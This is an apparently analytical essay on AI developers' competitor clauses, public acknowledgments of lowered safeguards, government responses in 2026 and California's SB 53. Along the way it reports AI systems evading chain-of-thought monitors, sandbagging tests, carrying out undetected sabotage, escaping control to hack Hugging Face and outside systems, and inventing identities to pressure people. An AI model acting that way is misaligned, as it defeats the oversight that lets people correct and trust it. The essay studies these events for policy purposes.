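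OpenAI stated in its launch-day summary that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra has more control over that reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI put this disclosure fifth in a list of seven points, most of which describe improvements, and had already judged the safeguards sufficient. But it did tell the public that an important protection had become less reliable, even though no competitor clause required it to. The decline was a property of the new model, which is easier to admit than a decision to give up protection for commercial reasons.

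Later changes to Astra's safeguards may be harder to follow. OpenAI warned before the launch that its filters would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and said it planned to keep "calibrating" them to reduce this. That could mean making the filters more accurate, so that they stop fewer harmless requests but just as many dangerous ones, or making them more lenient, so that they stop fewer of both. Customers would notice fewer interruptions either way, but only OpenAI would know whether the share of attacks getting through had risen, for example from 5% to 10%. If it had, and OpenAI had not cited a rival as the reason, section 4.3 would not require the company to say anything.

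The July breach showed how little outsiders knew about OpenAI's protections. OpenAI had been monitoring its coding agents and its biggest training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It had left the model that escaped unmonitored because it underestimated what that model could do, according to Pachocki's account in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had not lowered a safeguard in this case, but if the public could not tell that the monitoring was missing, it would not have noticed if OpenAI had switched it off.

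Outsiders could not establish whether the team responsible for the framework still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reorganising a team does not change any filter or trigger a duty to announce anything, but it could affect how carefully the company applies the framework.

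OpenAI has since become more open about safeguards that fail. On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. According to the same report, OpenAI's policy is to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not anyone was harmed, and to disclose the failure where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. As described, the policy covers safeguards that fail, but it is unclear whether it also covers safeguards that OpenAI chooses to relax.

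## Whether an acknowledgment works as an alarm to governments

An acknowledgment that fails to restrain a developer could still help by warning governments. If competition is wearing down safeguards across the industry, a government can set a minimum for every developer, which no single company can do. For an announcement to bring that about, all of these things have to happen:

- The developer admits that competition has made it less safe.
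- Officials notice the admission.
- They believe it and think it serious.
- They have the power to act, or can get it.
- They act on the whole industry.

A government that acted only against the developer that acknowledged lowering its safeguards would leave the rival's unprotected model in use and discourage other developers from making similar acknowledgments.

An acknowledgment can be unlikely to lead to industry-wide action even if each step along the way has a reasonable chance. Suppose officials have an 80% chance of noticing it, a 60% chance of believing it once they notice, a 50% chance of having the power to act, and a 40% chance of using that power on the whole industry. The overall chance of action is then about 10%. Even if officials were certain to notice and believe the acknowledgment, the chance would rise only to 20%. Further acknowledgments might not add much, since a government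 that lacks the power or the will to act on one will probably still lack it when the next one comes.

### Who is supposed to hear it

Anthropic intends its acknowledgments to alert governments. Under its earlier policy, if Anthropic used the competitor clause, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to publish key materials about its models, partly to "advance the public dialogue on the regulation of frontier AI model risks". Its current policy sometimes requires it to report on its advocacy, which is a weaker duty because a company can truthfully report that it has done very little.

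OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't mention governments, so if OpenAI used it, officials would have to find the announcement themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a Politico report that OpenAI did support regulation in another form. By mid-September, according to that report, it was backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

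Governments could easily miss one sentence in a system card. When OpenAI wanted people to notice its warning about Astra in August, it gave the news to Axios first. A company embarrassed by its announcement could publish it late on a Friday without alerting anyone.

There was a lot of other alarming news that month. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. Both appear in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted. By 19 August, every major developer had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A short notice about a biology filter would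 probably have received little attention.

Even officials who noticed an acknowledgment might not learn about the more urgent problem. In the example of the eleven groups, that problem is developer B's unprotected model, which accounts for nearly all the expected attacks. Under OpenAI's clause, developer A would have to announce its own change but would not have to name B.

### Whether officials would believe it

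Critics of the 2026 warnings often questioned the companies' motives. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent (2026) was harsher in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competitors. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

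The evidence on how much such warnings have harmed Anthropic is mixed. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a report in The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone the warnings down, which suggests they did not consider them good marketing. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. The September essay evidently did not scare investors away, however. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that about ten weeks later the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

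An admission of having weakened safeguards should be easier to believe than a general warning, because a company has less reason to make it falsely. Imagine 100 occasions on which a developer might speak up, 20 of them dangerous. Suppose developers issue a general warning on 18 of the 20 dangerous occasions, but also on 24 of the 80 harmless ones, because warnings can bring them attention and favourable rules. An official who hears a warning should then put the chance of real danger at 43% (18 out of 42). If admissions are so embarrassing that developers make them on only 4 of the harmless occasions, but still on 18 of the dangerous ones, the chance rises to 82% (18 out of 22).

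However, an acknowledgment under a competitor clause combines an embarrassing admission with an excuse. Officials can probably believe the admission that the developer has lowered its safeguards. But a company using the clause opportunistically would give the same excuse, that a rival left it no good alternative, so officials might blame one company's greed when the whole industry has a problem.

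Some officials might not give a company credit for speaking against its own interest. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that President Trump asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them, and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". An official who reasons this way would be suspicious of a statement because it hurts the company.

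On the other hand, officials who distrust AI companies may be more willing to regulate them. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked colleagues whether they trusted companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves, and concluded that the rules had to be mandatory. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei, reached a similar conclusion. An acknowledgment that looked opportunistic might therefore persuade some legislators more than one that looked honest.

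### Acting too late, or in the wrong direction

Governments act more slowly than AI developers. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A competitor clause delays the warning further, because a developer can use it only after a rival's dangerous model exists, and OpenAI has not promised advance notice. In the example of the eleven groups, we expect 0.11 attacks each year, so if a law took two years to pass, we should expect 0.22 attacks in the meantime. If B had published its model's weights, the law could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

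Some legislators expect to act quickly only after a disaster. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the November election, and that otherwise Congress should take up the issue after the election. He was co-sponsoring a bill to regulate AI, so even a supporter of regulation saw a warning as less urgent than actual harm.

A government could also believe an acknowledgment and conclude that its own companies need fewer restrictions. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on AI development, arguing that the United States would lose its "edge to China". Suppose an American developer announced that it was relaxing its filters because a Chinese company had released an equally capable model without any. An official who thought like Johnson could take this as proof that the filters had been slowing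 America down. Such an official would see an American company catching up with the competitor they worry about most.

Every government can read a public acknowledgment, though, and governments differ in their powers and priorities. In August 2026 the European Union gained the power to inspect AI models due for release there, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them. It could respond to an acknowledgment that the US government ignored, but only by regulating what developers offer in Europe.

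### The warnings of 2026

No developer appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause, so the best available evidence is how the US government responded to other public warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic issued three of these between August and November 2026, counting OpenAI's two August posts as one. Neither company acknowledged weakening a safeguard in any of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
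|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face; members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its two-week training pause |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| 14–15 September | Trump and Johnson reject new regulation |
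| 19 September | Trump announces an AI task force and a future "AI czar" |
| 29 September | Trump and AI executives sign a voluntary commitment; one senator blocks a safety bill |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay and proposes legislation |

The bills legislators were discussing in August were older than OpenAI's warning. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models. On 6 August, the day before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, Representative Ted Lieu urged Congress on television to pass the bill that year, arguing that models were already hacking other companies. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported on 23 July that the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports, came out of a broader bill. The break-in at Hugging Face gave Lieu a reason to act, but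 OpenAI's August announcements cannot have caused either bill. The European Union's new powers came from a law it had passed two years earlier.

OpenAI did not ask for legislation in either August post. It addressed the first to "the public and the safety and security communities" and promised to work with government agencies on testing. It did not mention any government in the second. The August case is a poor test of how officials respond to an alarm, because OpenAI was mainly describing how it was handling the problem itself and because Congress is usually in recess for most of August.

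Amodei's September essay is a better test. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping build its successors. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and asked for common safety standards among developers in democratic countries and for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

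Officials noticed within three days, but the most powerful ones dismissed it. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But Johnson also announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence".

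Other legislators were more receptive. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found a broader willingness to regulate but predicted a slow process. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) noted that members had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI. But *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to lead. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

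The White House meeting took place 17 days after the essay. Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which said that each company was responsible for developing its own technology safely and that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". When reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

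On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards for developers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that it gave the board and the department too much authority. Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he was working with senators from both parties on a different bill about catastrophic risk. At least by that account, the alarm failed with Cruz because he disagreed about who should have power, not because he disbelieved it.

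Amodei's essay probably helped bring about the White House meeting, given how soon afterward Johnson announced it, but it was not the only cause. The White House had already stepped up talks with AI executives in August as it worked on a framework for new models. Days before the essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. New reports of hacking by AI models were also still appearing. Senator Andy Kim, who supported Warner's bill, cited safety incidents that companies had disclosed in recent weeks. Nobody can tell from the dates how much the essay contributed.

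Amodei's later account is more favourable to the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He does not claim to have caused either.

That second essay also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. A company that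 gives up time in a race is harder to accuse of marketing, although a wealthy leader can withstand a delay better than its pursuers can.

Amodei asked Congress for five things, including mandatory testing and a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If Congress enacted and enforced that power, no American rival could lawfully release the kind of model that would let OpenAI use its competitor clause. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day the essay appeared. Legislation normally takes months at least, so in the first days of December it was too early to tell whether the request had worked.

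### What the warnings predict about an admission

The September warning was much more likely to be noticed than an acknowledgment normally would be. It was a long public essay in which the head of a leading company made a specific request for government help, and the heads of three rivals agreed. Within 17 days it had produced a voluntary commitment but no federal law, so one sentence in a system card would probably produce less.

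The comparison is less clear on whether officials would believe the company. Amodei was predicting what might happen in 6 to 12 months, and officials could dismiss that as speculation. A developer that had switched off a filter because of a named rival would be reporting something that had already happened, and a legislator could hold a hearing about it. The developer would also look worse than Amodei did. The 2026 warnings came from companies that said they were becoming more careful, so officials could reply, as Johnson did, that the companies were dealing with the problem. That reply would have been much harder to defend if the company had just announced that it was becoming less careful.

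Karnofsky predicted that nobody would react to an admission in a political climate like that of early 2026. By September the president was meeting AI executives about safety and senators were arguing over bills, so an admission then would have received more attention. The prediction may still be right about the outcome that matters, since attention had not yet produced binding rules. All of this evidence comes from a few months under one American administration just before an election, and a later Congress or another country might respond differently.

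### The antitrust suit

The September warning led to a lawsuit, a consequence Amodei had partly foreseen. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

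Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Huamani reports that they point to Amodei's essay and the other leaders' supportive replies on the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same idea is not obviously one. But a lawsuit can be expensive and distracting even if it fails.

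Amodei had suggested in the essay that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations between companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work could begin without one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who supports mandatory testing of AI models, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

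The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules. The suit's theory also does not seem to cover a developer's acknowledgment that it is lowering its own safeguards, since that developer would be competing harder.

Antitrust law could discourage a developer from saying what would make its acknowledgment most useful. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had relaxed a filter because of a rival's model and would restore the filter if the rival added protections. If the rival publicly accepted, both companies would be safer, but a plaintiff could describe the exchange as an agreement between competitors to make their products less useful. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise OpenAI not to name the rival or offer to restore the filter. The acknowledgment would then be less useful as an alarm, because it wouldn't tell governments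 which rival prompted the change or what would reverse it.

### Telling a testing body instead of the public

A developer could avoid some of these problems by reporting in confidence to a government body that tests AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AISI. The developer would know that somebody qualified had received the report. The report could also include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as which weapons questions now get past the developer's filter, or how it removed the protections from the rival's model. The testing body could then examine both models and judge whether the rival's was as dangerous as the developer claimed.

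A confidential report would also do less to encourage other developers to lower their own safeguards, because they could not cite a change they had not heard about. When Britain announced in 1936 that it was exceeding its destroyer limit, the United States and Japan soon followed.

The disadvantage is that a report only the government sees embarrasses the developer less. In the earlier case, a developer would gain 30 by relaxing a filter and lose 50 by admitting it publicly. Suppose it would lose only 5 by reporting the change confidentially. If outsiders would probably discover a hidden change, making the expected loss from concealment 60, the developer would keep its filter under a public rule but relax it under a confidential one. If discovery were unlikely and that expected loss were only 20, the developer would relax the filter under either rule. But under the confidential rule it would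 at least tell the government, because it would net 25 by reporting the change and only 10 by hiding it. Confidential reporting therefore gives the government more information where concealment is easy, but it loses most of the public rule's power to deter developers from relaxing safeguards.

A confidential alarm also depends heavily on the officials who receive it. A testing body can analyse a model, but somebody else usually decides whether to regulate. If the country's leaders consider the danger a hoax, they can ignore a secret report without anyone asking them why. If the report is public, opposition legislators can demand an explanation and other governments can act. In the Senate, Kim could cite the companies' safety incidents only because the companies had disclosed them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, made a related argument for a bill that would put responsibility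 for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of in the national security agencies.

Developers can both tell the public and inform governments. In August OpenAI published its concerns about Astra and promised government agencies a chance to test the model. If it used its competitor clause, it could likewise announce the change publicly and give a testing body the evidence. A testing body may also publish what it finds, as AISI did with Mythos, though developers might share less if they expected publication.

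The reporting channels proposed in 2026 mostly concern incidents. Warner's bill would require developers to report a safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents and check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation would need channels for telling the relevant people about failed safety checks. A company that deliberately relaxes a filter in a way its own framework permits has arguably not had an incident, failed a check or broken a commitment. It might not have to report the change through any of these channels unless the rules specifically mentioned such decisions.

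## Whether the law makes the promise binding

Suppose OpenAI weakens its filter for biological questions because of a rival's model and doesn't announce it. OpenAI would have broken its own promise, but no American or European law appears to require that particular announcement. However, several laws punish developers for breaking their published safety rules or misleading people about them. OpenAI's legal risk would depend on which of its documents the law enforces and what else it had told the public.

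### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

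- publish a safety framework for its frontier models and comply with it;
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
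- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework.

A statement does not break the last rule if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. If a weaker filter brings in an extra $5 million a month, as in an earlier example, one maximum penalty would equal about six days of that income. The Attorney General could allege several violations, though, and the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

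SB 53 gives little support to the marginal-risk argument behind competitor clauses. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore use this exclusion when the information is in a textbook, but not when it is available only from a rival's chatbot. The developer might still argue that its model does not contribute "materially" to attacks that the rival's model would have made possible anyway.

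SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds and safeguards, but the list does not include how the developer will respond to competitors.

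### A filter relaxed in silence

Suppose OpenAI relaxes the filter on a model already in use without changing any of its published documents. The table shows how SB 53 would probably apply.

| Duty | Would the silent change breach it? |
|---|---|
| Publish changes to the framework | No, because the text has not changed |
| Publish a transparency report | Probably not, because the filter is a separate program and the model is the same |
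| Summarise internal risks for the state | No, because the filter protects against outside users |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, unless the change leads to one |
| Comply with the framework | Only if the framework requires the stronger filter |
| Make no misleading statements | Possibly, if OpenAI has told the public that the stronger filter is in place |

The 30-day rule works as an acknowledgment requirement only for changes to the framework's text. A developer with a vaguely worded framework can weaken its safeguards substantially before it has to change that text.

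Employees could still report the change. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the people most likely to know that a filter has become weaker. They can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports on the second ground does not have to determine whether the company's silence was illegal. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. In the earlier model of concealment, this protection raises the chance that someone discovers a hidden change.

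### Which document the law enforces

OpenAI's statutory framework and its acknowledgment requirement are in different documents. OpenAI states that its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, but that document contains no competitor clause and no promise to announce lowered safeguards. The clause and the promise are in the Preparedness Framework, which also covers situations where OpenAI's practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

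Anthropic has made a similar division. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and says in a footnote that the company meets SB 53's requirements through "separate compliance frameworks". The promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk is in the voluntary policy. Anthropic's division is less clear than OpenAI's, because Anthropic also writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" without specifying which ones.

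On a narrow reading of SB 53, the state can enforce only the framework that a developer has designated, because the penalty applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI has identified which document is its framework. On this reading, OpenAI could use its competitor clause without acknowledging it, or delete the acknowledgment requirement without publishing a justification, and break neither of SB 53's rules about frameworks.

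On a broad reading of SB 53, a document's content matters more than what the company calls it. The law defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and the document it published under SB 53 "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the SB 53 document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that, by linking the documents this way, OpenAI made the Preparedness Framework part of its legal commitments.

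The narrow reading seems stronger for the acknowledgment requirement. SB 53 requires "a frontier AI framework", and a developer that has published one covering the ten topics has arguably done what the legislature wanted. OpenAI's cross-reference is to Appendix B, which covers who makes decisions, while the competitor clause is in section 4.3. Courts might also worry that companies would make fewer voluntary promises if all of them became enforceable. The best argument against the narrow reading is that it lets a company show the public a strict policy while a looser one governs its legal liability. No court appears to have decided the point.

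The division between the documents could also hurt OpenAI. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk", and the framework makes no exception for a rival's conduct. Lowering a safeguard in the way section 4.3 permits could therefore breach the document that SB 53 certainly covers, and announcing the change would be no defence. But OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk and sets no minimum performance for its filters, so the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach.

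### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, describes a model that writes software and carries out long tasks. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

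OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it.

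The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of early December 2026, no penalty or ruling over the release appears to be public.

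A developer accused of secretly using a competitor clause could defend itself in the same way. OpenAI's clause depends on words such as "adjustment" and "comparable", and the company would have interpreted them before any outsider knew of a dispute. SB 53 gives no state official the power to settle such questions in advance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power from the final bill and instead assigned the Department of Technology to make recommendations.

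The allegation also came three months before the Frontier Governance Framework. The argument in February was over what the Preparedness Framework meant, and the replies Nolan reports do not include a claim that the Preparedness Framework fell outside SB 53. OpenAI has been in a better position to make that claim since the Frontier Governance Framework came out in May.

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, this time about the newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Of the four dangers it covers, the framework sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Forlini reports that when OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra, it had not published which tier any of these models fell into for any of the four dangers. OpenAI said it was confident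 that it complied with the law. It also said that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of these models, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI could argue that it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 still requires a company to summarise the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI's reply may also weaken the narrow reading of the law. If the company relies on its work under the Preparedness Framework to show that it complies with SB 53, it will find it harder to argue that the framework has no legal force.

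Outsiders could spot the missing tiers by reading three system cards, but they could not detect a missing acknowledgment that way, because nobody expects one until a safeguard has been lowered.

### When silence becomes misleading

SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer makes them. Suppose OpenAI reports on its website that a filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, then relaxes the filter so that it stops only 80 and doesn't update the page. The Attorney General could argue that the page now misleads readers about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which framework the state can enforce.

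A more ambitious argument is that if OpenAI used the clause without announcing it, the acknowledgment requirement itself would become misleading, because readers of section 4.3 will assume that the clause has not been used. But OpenAI published that promise in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and breaking a promise later does not prove that it was a lie when made. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that leaving the promise online amounted to a new statement, and then prove that OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival's model. OpenAI could attribute the change to its ordinary review under section 4.2.

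Anthropic would find it harder to avoid making a statement, since it has promised to publish Risk Reports regularly. If it reported that the risk was low while its leaders believed it was high, it would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The state could penalise that even though the promise to publish is voluntary. The state could do much less if Anthropic did not know how high the risk was.

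A pending case could show how far courts will hold a developer to its safety assurances. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, using the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It calls OpenAI's assurances misleading and says the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These claims are unproven, but if a court accepts the state's theory, a developer could be liable for advertising safeguards that it had quietly dropped, without anyone having to settle which of its documents SB 53 covers.

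California wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. A defendant would owe $1 million for 400 misleading statements if each were one violation, but up to $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers were one. The state also wants the court to order the defendants to stop the practices and surrender any profits from them. Surrendering the profits would be a particularly good deterrent to lowering safeguards without declaring it, because the developer would lose what it had gained from the weaker safeguard.

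The same suit suggests how much a developer can leave undisclosed. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave investigators the count without the details the state had asked for, and answered the state's subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

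Other consumer-protection laws offer a similar route. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability would affect the decisions of an executive who expects the company to pay any fine.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC has long used this law against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which, like safeguard commitments, are promises that companies write for themselves. In 2026 it was investigating AI developers, and in such an investigation it can compel a company to hand over internal documents, where the evidence of an undeclared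 lowering of safeguards would be.

Deception law fits promises about privacy better than promises about a filter on weapons questions. A customer whose data a company sells has lost something, and might have chosen another service. A ChatGPT subscriber loses nothing directly when a biology filter is weakened, and may be pleased to see fewer refusals, while most of the people endangered are not customers. The FTC would have to show that subscribers care enough about the safeguard for it to affect what they buy, whereas SB 53 protects the public whether or not anyone bought anything. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

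### How California would find out

Early critics of SB 53 thought detection was its weakest point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Both of the Midas Project's accusations fit this description, since the small nonprofit found the alleged breaches by comparing public documents.

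*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check what they claim. According to the report, the law is useful chiefly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The report also says California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, even though the state passed laws on independent assessment and AI auditors in 2026. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices still unsettled. This matters for the acknowledgment requirement because, if a framework specified how well each filter must perform, a company that silently lowered a filter below that level would clearly breach the framework.

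California's incident reporting rules would not fill the gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury or the event fits another part of the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. Since the reporting rules did not cover hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company, they would not cover a decision to relax a filter.

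### The European Code of Practice

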